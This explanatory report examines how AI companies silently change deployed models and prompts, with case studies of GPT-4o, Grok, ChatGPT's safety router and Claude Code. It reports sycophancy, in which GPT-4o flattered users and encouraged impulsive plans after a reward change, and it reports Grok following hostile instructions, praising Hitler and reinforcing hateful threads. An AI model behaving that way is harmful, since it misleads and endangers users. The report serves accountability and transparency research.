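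Requests to an Anthropic model fail after the company retires it, which is inconvenient but makes the change obvious. When OpenAI removed GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT on 11 March 2026, however, existing conversations continued automatically on newer models. A single conversation could therefore contain earlier answers from GPT-5.1 followed by new ones from GPT-5.3 Instant.

Developers can compare two snapshots only while both are available, so retiring one also ends the chance to check what changed. Anthropic acknowledges that researchers lose models they need for comparative studies. As it explains in *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, it has committed to preserving the weights of retired models. It also hopes to make past models public again at some point. Until then, outsiders cannot use the stored weights, although researchers can apply for continued access to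 at least one retired model, Claude Opus 4.1.

Companies can change their notices after publishing them. Anthropic lists its retirements by the date it announced them, but the entry for August 2025 recommends replacing Claude Sonnet 3.5 with Claude Sonnet 5.5, a model that did not exist until 2026. Anthropic has evidently updated the recommendation without marking the edit. Current advice is more useful to customers, but the entry no longer shows what Anthropic told them at the time. Between June and August 2026, OpenAI tidied the grammar of two old release notes, also without marking the edits.

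OpenAI's notice about retiring GPT-5.6 Sol is dated 23 November, but Releasebot first logged it on 3 December. A notice dated 24 November had appeared in Releasebot's log on 24 November. OpenAI may have posted the retirement notice late under an earlier date, or Releasebot may have missed it at first.

Outsiders can track these pages much as NewsDiffs tracked articles. The independent site Tech Dev Notes logs edits to Google's Gemini documentation. On 30 September 2026, it recorded that Google had replaced "No shutdown date announced" with 22 October for three versions of its video model Veo. Google's business customers can also query its *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* as a database. But these tools only detect edits to documentation, so they would not reveal an undocumented change to a model.

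### The Silent Updates Scorecard

The most detailed comparison of these practices is the Silent Updates Scorecard by Abraham and Bucknall. It covers seven hosts, which run models from several developers, and nine companies that offer their own models through an API. One researcher used public documents and ordinary API access to answer 29 questions about each of the nine companies, and linked every score to evidence. A company could earn up to 37 points, or 35 if it had no chatbot.

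The mean score was 16.4 points. OpenAI scored 23, Cohere 22, Anthropic 20 and Google 18. xAI, Mistral and DeepSeek scored 15 each, AI21 scored 12 and Meta 8. Cohere has no comparable chatbot, and it earned a slightly larger share of the points available to it than OpenAI did. The answers to individual questions are more informative than these totals.

| What the company provides | Companies |
|---|---|
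| Versioned or dated model names in the API | 9 of 9 |
| Release notes or a changelog | 8 of 9 |
| Safety results in numbers | 7 of 9 |
| Safety comparisons between versions | 6 of 9 |
| Documentation of a name that customers can pin | 5 of 9 |
| Notes on behaviour changes in individual models | 3 or 4 of 9 (the paper gives both) |
| Terms that permit outside benchmarking | 3 of 9 |
| A list of the snapshot behind each alias | 2 of 9 |
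| Notes that flag safety-relevant changes | 2 of 9 |
| A safety evaluation that names the exact snapshot | 1 of 9, in part |
| Chatbot updates in the developer changelog | 1 of 7 |
| The snapshot behind the chatbot | 0 of 7 |
| A usage policy for a specific version | 0 of 9 |
| A way to trace a live answer to a published evaluation | 0 of 9 |

Most of these companies test their models for safety and publish the results. The zeros reflect the lack of a link between those results and the products. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, which reports its safety tests, lists the tested models as gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-main, while a developer using the API can request gpt-5-2025-08-07. The card does not connect these names, so the developer cannot tell which snapshot produced the published results.

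Anthropic came closest to making that connection. Its system card for Claude Opus 4.7 states that the company ran the evaluations on the final released snapshot, but some results for dangerous capabilities are the highest scores among several internal versions, including versions without safeguards. Outsiders also have only Anthropic's word that the API serves the model described in the card.

The seven hosts were scored on a separate set of four questions. Six scored 3 and Fireworks AI scored 2, but the hosts differ in useful ways that these scores don't show. Together AI is the only host that discloses the numerical precision at which it runs each model, so the others could presumably do the same. Replicate labels each deployment with a content hash, a code computed from the deployed files, and keeps old versions available. Abraham and Bucknall argue that an evaluator who records the hash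 can later verify that the model is identical. This slightly overstates what the hash can verify, because Replicate also supplies the hash, and the evaluator has to trust that those files are producing the answers.

A model can also behave differently, or stay available longer, on another company's service. By default, Microsoft's Azure applies a content filter to OpenAI's models that OpenAI's own API does not apply. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its API on 20 April 2026, while Amazon's Bedrock service listed it until 10 September.

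Six of the nine companies lost a point because their terms restrict benchmarking, although only Cohere's mention it explicitly. The other five have broader clauses against competing products, which Abraham and Bucknall think could plausibly cover benchmarking. As evidence, they cite a July 2025 dispute in which Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude under such a clause. Press reports listed benchmarking among Anthropic's concerns. But the two companies are direct competitors, and academic researchers regularly publish tests of both companies' models.

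The totals need some caution because they come from a single rater. A co-author checked whether the evidence supported the scores but did not rescore the companies, so nobody knows how often two raters would disagree. They might well have disagreed about OpenAI's changelog. The Scorecard credits only Mistral with including chatbot updates in its changelog, yet OpenAI's entries for February and March 2026 record that an alias had moved to ChatGPT's newest model. OpenAI may have received no credit because those entries do not describe the new behaviour.

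The weighting is debatable too. Three of the six questions about retirement have answers in days, which are scored from 0 to 3. A company can therefore earn 12 of the 37 points for its retirement policy, but only one for describing behaviour changes in its changelog. It could get a respectable total while disclosing almost nothing about silent updates. Meta's low score may partly reflect restricted access to its API, which prevented the researchers from checking several answers directly.

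Practices have also changed since the researchers consulted the companies' documents in May 2026. The Scorecard gives credit for settings that make a model's answers repeatable. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September, does not let developers set the temperature, which controls randomness. Anthropic removed the same setting from the 21 October version of its API.

Other reviews reached similar conclusions. *The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served*, an audit for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), checked 13 developers and hosts for a versioned model in the safety evaluation, a matching identifier in the API, and a clear account of when a change in behaviour leads to new tests or limits earlier safety claims. No company documented all three. The researchers also ran four small probes of live systems. Behaviour varied between services running DeepSeek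 V3, between languages within one deployment, and over 30 days of repeated prompts, but the researchers could not trace these differences to a cause.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores major developers on a much wider range of disclosures. Abraham and Bucknall report that disclosure after deployment was among the weakest areas across companies in the 2025 edition.

### Newsroom and company practice compared

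| | News publishers | AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger for a note | A factual error, and sometimes a false impression | A launch, retirement or price change; for behaviour, the company's own judgement |
| Placement | Usually on the article | On separate pages, often divided by product, and sometimes by email |
| Specificity | The corrected fact, sometimes with the error | Usually the direction of a change, seldom its size or the snapshot |
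| Old version | Usually overwritten, but anyone can save a copy | Often available to developers until retirement; only the company holds a copy of a closed model |
| Who can check | Anyone with both texts | The company; outsiders can only compare samples of answers |

AI companies preserve old versions for developers better than newspapers do for readers. A customer could run both snapshots of gpt-realtime-mini side by side, and Anthropic plans to keep its newest models available for at least a year after release. ChatGPT users are worse off than developers or newspaper readers, because a new version of GPT-5.3 Instant replaces the old one in the application and they cannot go back.

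Newsrooms and AI companies have similar trouble deciding when to publish a note. Newsroom rules are based on errors. A warmer tone or a new order of arguments is not an error, so those rules would not require a note for many of the changes that matter most in a model. The same difficulty arose with the New York Times article on Elon Musk's childhood.

Changes are harder to detect in a language model than in an article. An article is a single text, so if a paragraph differs from a copy saved the day before, an editor has changed it. A language model can give many different replies to the same question, some more likely than others. Two different replies may come from the same unchanged model, so an outsider has to ask many times before and after a suspected update and compare the distributions of replies.

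To detect a change, an outsider needs to have started recording the model's answers before the update. NewsDiffs could save a complete article, including sentences that nobody had yet thought to question, but outsiders can't copy a closed model. They can save only its answers to the questions somebody asked. Users also don't all have the same model at the same time, as the two versions of GPT-6 in ChatGPT show.

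A company that retrains a model may not know exactly what has changed. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI announced that it had made GPT-4o "more proactive and better at guiding conversations toward productive outcomes". Four days later it reversed the update because the model was too agreeable. The announcement was public and dated, but it omitted the effect that users cared about most, and OpenAI may not have recognised that effect when it wrote the entry. Companies can always disclose an update's date and snapshot, even when they cannot list all its consequences.

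The newspaper model works better for changes to a text or a setting. OpenAI knew which thinking-time settings it had meant to reduce in January 2026 and could have announced those cuts the same day. A system prompt is text, so if a company publishes each version, anyone can compare it word by word with the previous one.

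## What published system prompts reveal and what they miss

Outsiders can compare two versions of a system prompt word by word only if the company publishes them, and most companies don't. Some instruct their models to keep the prompts confidential, according to *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026), a paper on how users see system prompts.

### Which companies publish their prompts

In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, found that two of eight developers, Anthropic and xAI, published their chatbots' system prompts. It recorded "no transparency" for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud. The institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, added the French company Mistral, which also published nothing, and reported no change among the other six.

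The institute defines full transparency as releasing the exact prompts in use, keeping a version history and explaining the main design decisions. Anthropic comes closest. It has published prompts for Claude's website and mobile apps since August 2024, and each model now has its own page with a dated entry for each version. Anthropic also publishes prompts quickly. Claude Opus 4.7 came out on 16 April 2026, and two days later the programmer Simon Willison (2026) compared its prompt with the previous model's in *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7*.

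In *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics* (2026), Willison compared the prompts for Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. Anthropic had added a ban on reproducing song lyrics, even when users paste in the lines one at a time and call the song their own. It had removed the instruction to give an abusive user one warning before ending the conversation. According to an automated summary Willison generated, Anthropic had also dropped rules against encouraging dependence, such as one against inviting users to keep talking. This change would be very hard to spot from a few conversations. Willison suspects that the ban on lyrics was a response to lawsuits from two music publishers, reported days earlier, but without an explanation from Anthropic, this is an inference from the timing.

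xAI publishes its prompts on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. xAI describes the collection as covering its Grok chat assistant and the @grok bot, which replies to people who tag it on the social network X. When the Future of Life Institute finished gathering evidence in June 2026, xAI had last updated the collection in December 2025. The institute's list of the contents includes Grok 3 and Grok 4 but not Grok 4.1, the model it was grading. Perhaps xAI had stopped changing its prompts, or perhaps it had stopped publishing the changes. The long gap may be why Willison called Anthropic the only major lab that publishes its chat prompts, while the institute still gave xAI credit.

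### The unpublished parts

Anthropic acknowledges on its *System prompts* page that its record is incomplete too. For current models, the company publishes one version of the core prompt, which it uses in some chats with web search off. It doesn't publish the versions it uses in other chats, including all those with web search on, and the published updates don't apply to the API.

The missing text is much longer than the published text. *Configuration, Not Conscience* (Patsakis, Argyropoulos and Alepis, 2026) matched five of Anthropic's published prompts with leaked copies for the same models. The published prompts averaged 3,080 words and the leaked ones 20,215. In four of the five pairs, 76 to 94 per cent of the published prompt's five-word sequences also appeared in the leaked copy, which suggests that those leaks are largely genuine. For Sonnet 4.6 the figure was only 38 per cent.

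Most of the additional text in the leaked prompts concerns tools, such as web search and file creation. A simple classifier assigned about 35 per cent of the published words to safety policy but only 9 per cent of the leaked words, so someone who reads only the published version will overestimate how much of the prompt is about safety. The leaked prompts still contain more safety text, roughly 1,800 words compared with 1,060 in the published ones, so Anthropic seems to leave out some safety rules as well as tool descriptions. These figures are rough because the classifier correctly labelled only 35 of the 48 passages used to check it.

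An incomplete record can also make a moved instruction look deleted. The published prompt for Fable 5.1 no longer mentioned the tool for ending conversations, probably because Anthropic had moved those instructions to an unpublished section. When Willison asked Claude about the tool, it described detailed rules for using it and said they came from a separate block after the core prompt. Models can be wrong about their own instructions, but this account fits Anthropic's statement that it publishes only part of the text.

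When companies don't publish their system prompts, researchers have to rely on leaks. *AISPA* (2026), an audit of system prompts, used leaked copies and acknowledges that companies may have changed the prompts since, and that its sample may favour products whose prompts are easy to extract. It found that copies of the same prompt in different collections largely agreed, which is some reassurance, though collections can also agree because they copied the same leak.

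| Product | What outsiders can read |
|---|---|
| Claude website and apps | One version of the core prompt, with dated changes |
| Claude's tool descriptions and feature blocks | Leaks, and whatever Claude repeats on request |
| Claude Code and Claude Cowork | Nothing in Anthropic's published collection |
| Grok chat assistant and @grok bot | Prompts on GitHub, last updated in December 2025 when checked in June 2026 |
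| Grok's personas | Prompts that Grok's website exposed |
| OpenAI's Codex coding tool | Its base instructions for GPT-5.5 |
| ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's chatbot | Leaks |

The Codex instructions, which Willison (2026) noted in April, show that a company can disclose the instructions for one product but not another. OpenAI gets no credit for the Codex instructions on the institute's indicator.

### Grok from February to July 2025

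xAI began publishing Grok's prompts after two embarrassing changes to them. In February 2025, X users asked Grok who spread the most misinformation and told it to show its reasoning. Its reasoning included an instruction to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Igor Babuschkin, an xAI engineer, confirmed the instruction and blamed a former OpenAI employee who had not yet absorbed xAI's culture. According to Fortune (2025), Babuschkin said that xAI had reversed the change once users pointed it out and that Musk was not involved, and concluded that "the system is working as it should".

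Babuschkin had a point, because xAI let Grok repeat its prompt on request and users caught the problem quickly. But they caught it only because somebody asked the right question while the instruction was in place. xAI did not yet keep a public history of its prompts, so nobody could look up when the instruction first appeared.

Removing the instruction did not bring back the old answers. *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025), from the news site The Decoder, reports that in April Grok still wasn't naming Musk and Trump as major sources of misinformation, although xAI said the prompt had not changed. The Decoder suspected other controls, such as further training, but different search results could also explain the answers. Babuschkin replied "Good point" to a call for more transparency about such controls.

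In the early hours of 14 May, an employee changed the @grok bot's prompt without authorisation. The bot began raising "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions, including ones about a dog picture and a baseball player. xAI restored the previous prompt and promised to publish its prompts on GitHub, prevent employees from changing them without review and monitor Grok's answers around the clock. On 15 May Grok also cast doubt on the number of Jews killed in the Holocaust. The Decoder thought this might be a side effect of the same change, since the temporary prompt, as Grok reported it, called for scepticism towards mainstream narratives. xAI did not say at the time whether the two were connected.

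In July, the new public record let readers check a claim about how Grok's instructions had changed. Just after the 4 July holiday, xAI told Grok to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased" and not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims that it could substantiate. The wording of two months earlier had only warned Grok against automatically deferring to mainstream authority or media. In an interview for *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025), Lucas Hansen, co-founder of the nonprofit CivAI, compared the two versions and called the new one more aggressive.

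On 8 July the @grok bot praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". The new line about politically incorrect claims in its system prompt seemed the obvious cause. Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute said in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) that a single sentence can fundamentally change how such a system responds.

xAI blamed different sentences. In the apology quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, it explained that an update had unexpectedly added a set of deprecated instructions, which were live for 16 hours. xAI had run ablations, experiments that remove parts of a system to see which ones matter, and identified three lines, reproduced by Willison (2025). One described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another asked it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering,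 and the last asked it to reply like a human and keep the exchange engaging. By xAI's account, these lines led the bot to reinforce hateful posts in the same thread.

Willison points out in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that the line about offending people does not appear anywhere in the history of xAI's published prompts. xAI may have retired it before May, when the public history began. But if xAI's explanation is right, the bot was following that line on 8 July while the public record showed a prompt without it. Someone relying on the record would have blamed the very similar published sentence about "politically incorrect" answers. xAI evidently considered that sentence safe enough, because it restored a prompt allowing such answers on 15 July. Outsiders can't test xAI's explanation properly because they have only the three lines it chose to quote.

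Also on 15 July, xAI announced that it had adjusted Grok 4's prompts to address two new faults, and it posted the changes on GitHub as it had promised. Grok 4 had replaced Grok 3 six days earlier. When users asked for its surname, it searched the web and found the "MechaHitler" meme. When they asked for its opinion, it sometimes looked up what Musk or xAI had said. Because the changes were public, Willison (2025) could quote the new wording the same day, including the requirement that answers "stem from your independent analysis".

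### Replaying old prompts

The New York Times also used the archive to run an experiment for its 2025 investigation *How Elon Musk is Remaking Grok in His Image*. According to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*, the reporters took 41 political questions from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, and put them to Grok through the API, each time supplying a system prompt that xAI had used on a particular date. This approximated earlier versions of Grok that users could no longer reach. WUSF (2025), a Florida radio station, reports that the newspaper examined thousands of answers, which suggests that it asked each question many times.

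One question was whether the political left or right had been more violent since 2016. With the 16 May prompt, Grok declined to answer "without neutral statistics". In June, Musk accused Grok of "parroting legacy media" after it described right-wing violence as deadlier. With the 6 July prompt, Grok answered that the left had been associated with more violent incidents. This change from declining to take a position to taking one is a value shift.

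By 11 July, Grok's answers to more than half of the 41 questions had moved to the right, particularly on government and the economy. About a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination, according to a passage quoted by FlowingData, a site about data graphics. The overall movement was to the right, but much less uniform than the headlines suggested. The Decoder reports that Grok "still leaned left" on social topics, which blurs the difference between moving left and ending up on the left.

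A replay is strong evidence about the prompt because, as in a controlled experiment, the question and the model stay the same and only the prompt changes. Any consistent difference in the answers must therefore come from the prompt. This is how the Times could show that a few sentences were enough to move many of Grok's political answers, which no one could have established by watching posts on X. Anyone with the archived prompt can repeat the test for as long as the model remains available.

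For the same reason, a replay provides no evidence about changes in the weights. If xAI had retrained Grok in June, a reporter who replayed the May prompt in August would be combining old instructions with new weights, and would see no sign that the weights had changed. This matters for July 2025 in particular, because people using Grok that week got both a new prompt and a new model. The replay can isolate the effect of the prompt but can't show how much Grok 4 added to it.

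WUSF reports that Grok named "misinformation and disinformation" as the greatest threat to Western civilisation. Musk promised to "fix that by morning", and Grok's answer then became "low fertility rates". Replaying the question with the new prompt could show whether the prompt was enough to produce that answer, but not whether xAI also made other changes overnight.

A replay also omits the conditions in which people used the original system. The worst replies in July came from a bot that was reading hostile threads on X, and xAI blamed instructions to match their tone. A survey question sent through the API doesn't include such a thread. Grok 4's trouble with its surname depended on what a web search returned that week, and an archived prompt cannot reproduce those results.

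The Times also tested a version for businesses, which The Decoder calls "Unprompted Grok". Its answers were much more neutral, closer to those of ChatGPT and Gemini. The Decoder concludes that the public Grok's slant came from deliberate editorial choices. Given the replays, that is probably true of much of the slant, but "unprompted" may be misleading. By November 2025, xAI's GitHub collection included prefixes that xAI added to API requests. If xAI was already adding them during the tests, the business version also had some of xAI's instructions.

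A system prompt can also change when the model's behaviour doesn't. Anthropic's prompt for Opus 4.7 no longer states that Donald Trump is president, because the new model's training data was recent enough to include that fact. A reader who saw only the deletion might expect the model to name the wrong president.

### What would make the record trustworthy

After the July episode, Willison urged xAI to make its GitHub collection update automatically whenever it deployed a new prompt. Employees who copy the text by hand can forget or post it late, and someone who adds an unauthorised line is unlikely to publish it. If the same software had deployed and published each prompt, the edit of 14 May would have become public as soon as it took effect.

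Automatic publication would also show when each change took effect. The Decoder dates xAI's "politically incorrect" instruction to 6 July, while Hansen dated it to 7 July. When a person posts the text by hand, the date on GitHub shows only when they posted it, which may not be when Grok began using it. Such dates are also easy to alter. Willison's archive of Claude's prompts openly uses artificial dates to match each version to the day Anthropic released it. Outsiders would therefore still need an independent copy, made at the time, to be sure that a company had not altered the record.

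The record would also have to cover every product. xAI's description of its collection mentions the chat assistant and the bot, but Grok also has personas with their own instructions. 404 Media's *Grok Exposes Underlying Prompts for Its AI Personas* reports that people learned of these only because Grok's website exposed them. One was instructed to convince users that a secret global cabal controls the world. An official copy would also have settled the confusion over Grok 4 Heavy, an expensive version that appeared to refuse to show its prompt. Willison first treated this as a retreat from openness, then added that it might be a display fault, or that Heavy might only be finding the ordinary Grok 4 prompt through a web search.

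The last requirement concerns text that a company's software inserts when a conversation starts. Fable 5.1's published prompt contains a placeholder for the current date and time, which is harmless because anyone can guess the value. Grok's prompts are templates with switches. In the Grok 3 file of May 2025, reposted by Volcengine's *Grok 系统提示词最新完整版*, one switch removes the lines about searching the web and another adds lines about remembering earlier conversations. Two independent switches allow four prompts, and ten would allow 1,024. The template is useful, but a user who gets a strange answer also needs to know how the switches were set. A company could show each user the complete prompt for their own conversation without publishing anyone's stored memories.

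Companies have reasons to resist publishing their system prompts. Published instructions can help people get round them, and Patsakis and colleagues avoided highlighting individual lines for that reason, even though their sources were already public. Critics, including lawyers, can also quote the text against the company. In July 2026 the British MP Jess Asato, who is suing xAI over sexualised images, published a claim that cites Grok's system prompt. JURIST's *UK lawmaker suing Musk’s xAI to stop Grok generating sexualized images* (2026) reports that her lawyers allege the prompt placed "no restrictions on adult sexual content or offensive content". According to a news summary in AInauten's *Labour MP suing Elon Musk’s xAI*, the claim relies on instructions that had been posted publicly. It also alleges that xAI weakened its safety filters, which a record of prompts would not show.

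Keeping such a history is not technically difficult. The company behind Grok, now called SpaceXSI, already keeps one for its legal terms. Its *Terms of Service* (2026) give the date of the latest revision, 12 October, and link to the previous version.

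## Incidents in which users noticed a change before it was explained

Users have often noticed that a model was behaving differently before its provider explained why. This happened once with Grok and twice with ChatGPT in 2025, and in spring 2026 with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. A related dispute began in June 2026, when readers of Anthropic's documentation for Claude Fable 5 found a safeguard that users could not see in operation. Some of these changes had effects that the providers had not foreseen, while others worked as intended but drew complaints about how little the providers had told people.

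### GPT-4o, April 2025

OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT over two days, 24 and 25 April 2025. It flattered people and encouraged their anger and impulsive plans, as OpenAI admitted on 2 May in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

The behaviour changed because OpenAI had altered the model's weights in post-training. In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals cover qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users, which sometimes favour agreeable answers. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward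 signal, which had been limiting flattery. OpenAI called this an early assessment and gave no measurements of how much each change contributed.

Before the launch, OpenAI ran its usual checks. The model did well on fixed test sets, and the small group of users in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt "slightly off", but they were more worried about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had no pre-launch test for sycophancy either, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered harm by malicious users. OpenAI launched the model on the strength of the good test results, despite the testers' unease.

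The A/B test was a particularly weak check on this update because OpenAI had just trained the model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it lists among the things such tests measure. A model trained this way should score well on those ratings whether or not its advice has improved.

By Sunday 27 April, after two days of watching user feedback and its own data, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. Late that night it edited the system prompt to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it started restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. Within five days, ChatGPT users could have used the new weights with the old prompt, the new weights with an edited prompt, and then the old weights again. Anyone comparing answers from that week would have had trouble telling which change they were seeing.

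OpenAI explained the problem in two posts. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a short post published after the rollback, attributed it to too much attention to short-term feedback and mentioned user ratings only as a normal part of training. The second post, on 2 May, disclosed that the ratings signal was new and that OpenAI had launched the model despite testers' doubts. Readers of the first post would have learned of a flaw in the method, but not that OpenAI had overruled a warning.

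OpenAI also admitted it had not proactively announced the update because it expected it to be "fairly subtle". Its 25 April release note had mentioned only improvements. The company said it would announce even subtle updates, list their known limitations, test for sycophancy and let volunteers try some updates early. Problems with personality or honesty could now block a launch even when the A/B results were good.

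### Safety routing in ChatGPT, September 2025

Less than five months later, ChatGPT users again discovered a change themselves. *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models*, a timeline by the pseudonymous user lex-au, dates the discovery to 27 September 2025. Posts on X reported that technical data from ChatGPT showed some messages going to an undocumented model called gpt-5-chat-safety instead of the model the user had selected.

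Many of the users who noticed the change were attached to GPT-4o. Users had demanded the older model's return when OpenAI made GPT-5 the default in August, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI rolls out safety routing system parental controls on ChatGPT*. This attachment probably helped them notice the change, since they knew how GPT-4o normally sounded.

Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, responded on 28 September in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025). OpenAI had started testing a "safety routing system", which could send a message on a sensitive or emotional topic to a reasoning model or to a version of GPT-5 designed for such conversations. The switch was temporary and applied to single messages.

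OpenAI had announced something similar on its blog in early September. But as The Decoder points out, the blog post described a safeguard for moments of "acute distress", whereas Turley's description covered any sensitive or emotional conversation. Someone whose dog has died may want to talk about it without being in acute distress, so even a careful reader of the post would not have expected the router to reroute that conversation.

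By Turley's account, the router was working as OpenAI intended, so there is no sign that an internal check failed. The company hadn't told people that the test had begun or how many topics it covered. Turley did not give a start date, so the delay between the change and the explanation is unknown.

Turley added that ChatGPT would name the active model if asked. This is a weak form of notice, because users who don't notice the switch have no reason to ask. heise online's *ChatGPT changes model for sensitive topics* observes that the switch can go unnoticed. ChatGPT also routes each message separately. "Which model are you?" is not an emotional question, so the router might send it to the default model even if the previous message went to a different one. Turley did not explain how ChatGPT would answer in that case.

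Subscribers could not turn the routing off. TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* quotes a subscriber who called the menu for choosing a model "basically UI theater". Others welcomed the extra care for vulnerable users, and OpenAI gave itself 120 days to improve the system. A label on each rerouted message would have addressed part of the objection without weakening the safeguard, but Turley did not offer one in the statement.

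### Claude Code, March and April 2026

Claude Code lets programmers hand work to Claude, which reads, edits and tests files. In March 2026 users began complaining that Claude Code had become careless and forgetful. Anthropic's postmortem, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on 23 April, traced the complaints to three changes in the software and instructions around the model. Anthropic found no fault in the API.

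The earliest change came on 4 March, when Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium because the model sometimes thought for so long at high effort that the program appeared to have frozen. In the company's tests, medium effort made the model slightly less capable and much faster on most tasks. Anthropic explained the change in a dialog inside the product, and the Claude Code changelog announced it the same day for subscribers to the Max and Team plans, so the update was not silent.

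Some users still missed the change. One wrote on the forum Hacker News that they had not known about the new default until the output "nosedived", and that they lost perhaps a day of work as a result. The setting was made more prominent, but most users stayed on medium, and Anthropic reversed the decision on 7 April. In that day's changelog, it announced a return to high effort for Team, Enterprise and API customers, among others, but did not mention Max subscribers. According to the postmortem, every user had a default of high or above by 23 April.

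The caching bug was harder to recognise. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation, as a record of why the model made its earlier edits. On 26 March, Anthropic shipped a change that was supposed to clear old reasoning once, when somebody returned to a session after more than an hour. This would have made the session quicker and cheaper to resume. Because of a bug, the program kept discarding reasoning on every later turn. Claude continued to work, but with less and less record of why it had chosen its approach, so it repeated itself and made odd choices of tool. Anthropic believes that the bug also used up people's allowances faster, because the altered conversations no longer matched the copies stored in the cache. It fixed the bug on 10 April. The changelog lists dozens of fixes under that date, but none is recognisable as this one.

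On 16 April, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7, which tended to write at length, and added a length limit to Claude Code's system prompt. The limit was 25 words between tool calls (actions such as opening a file) and 100 words in a final answer unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no harm. While investigating the complaints, Anthropic removed lines from the prompt to see what each one did and ran a wider range of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3 per cent drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and the company withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

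That 3 per cent is the only measurement of lost quality in the postmortem, and Anthropic does not name the evaluation behind it. The length limit was in place for only four days, starting weeks after the complaints began, so it can't explain most of them. Other published figures are weak evidence of how much quality fell. *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the security company TrustedSec measured a 47 per cent drop in code quality, but gives few details of the method. It also cites tests by another company, Veracode, in which Opus 4.7 introduced a vulnerability in 52 per cent of tasks. The older Opus 4.1 did so in 51 per cent, and a difference that small is little evidence of a sharp decline.

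Anthropic's tests missed the problems partly because many employees were using a different build of Claude Code from the public one. The caching bug also appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and an unrelated change to how the program displayed reasoning hid it in most command-line sessions. The faulty code passed human and automated review and several kinds of test, and engineers needed more than a week to confirm the cause.

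From 26 March to 7 April, the lower effort setting and the caching bug were both active, which added to the confusion. A programmer who had switched back to high effort would have encountered only the bug, while one who always started new sessions would have encountered only the lower effort. If they had discussed it, each might have doubted the other's account. Anthropic says that it began investigating in early March but at first could not distinguish the reports from the usual variation in feedback.

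Anthropic's public replies angered users further. According to Nolan, the company initially implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame, then described some of the changes as being for users' benefit and pointed to the changelog. Several people said they felt "gaslit". Anthropic denied that it had lacked transparency, saying that the postmortem documented the causes in full. Dave Kennedy, TrustedSec's chief executive, welcomed the explanation but thought that "a month to get this out is crummy". Anthropic could not have announced this bug before finding it, but it had fixed it by 10 April and did not publish the postmortem until 13 days later.

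Some customers suspected that Anthropic was rationing computing power because it was short of it. Lower effort and shorter histories save computation, and the company acknowledged that demand had strained its infrastructure. It also said that it never intentionally degrades its models. Nothing published so far shows how much cost influenced these decisions.

Anthropic reset everyone's usage limits and promised that more of its staff would use the public build. It said it would run broad evaluations on every change to Claude Code's system prompt, release riskier changes gradually, and explain product decisions through a new X account and GitHub threads. One commenter quoted in InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* had asked for each prompt change to be announced, but Anthropic did not promise to do this.

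InfoQ reports that a Reddit user found that the prompt still contained instructions to be brief after Anthropic said it had removed them. The phrases the user quoted differ from the sentence Anthropic withdrew, so they may have been separate instructions. The prompt was not public, so there was no official text to check them against.

### The audit of 6,852 session files

Most of the people complaining had only their impressions, but Stella Laurenzo, a senior director at the chip company AMD, had logs of her sessions to analyse. Laurenzo posted the analysis on GitHub on 2 April, three weeks before the postmortem, according to the website VibeCodeHQ. Ben Vanik, a collaborator, shared it as *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (2026). The analysis covers 6,852 session files and 234,760 tool calls between 30 January and 1 April.

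Its most useful measure is the number of files Claude read per edit, which fell from 6.6 in the period up to 12 February to 2.0 between 8 and 23 March. Meanwhile, the share of edits to files that Claude had not recently read rose from 6.2 to 33.7 per cent. A program can calculate both measures from saved logs, without anyone having to judge the quality of the code.

The dates pose a problem for both sides. The ratio had already fallen to 2.8 in the week of 16 February, more than two weeks before Anthropic lowered the default effort. InfoQ considers the reported symptoms a close match for the three causes in the postmortem, but none of those causes existed in February.

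Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, posting as bcherny, offered a better explanation in a Hacker News thread on 6 April. Opus 4.6 had launched on 9 February with adaptive thinking, in which the model sets how long it reasons. If that is the reason, much of the change the audit detected came from the public launch of a new model, and the later faults added to it.

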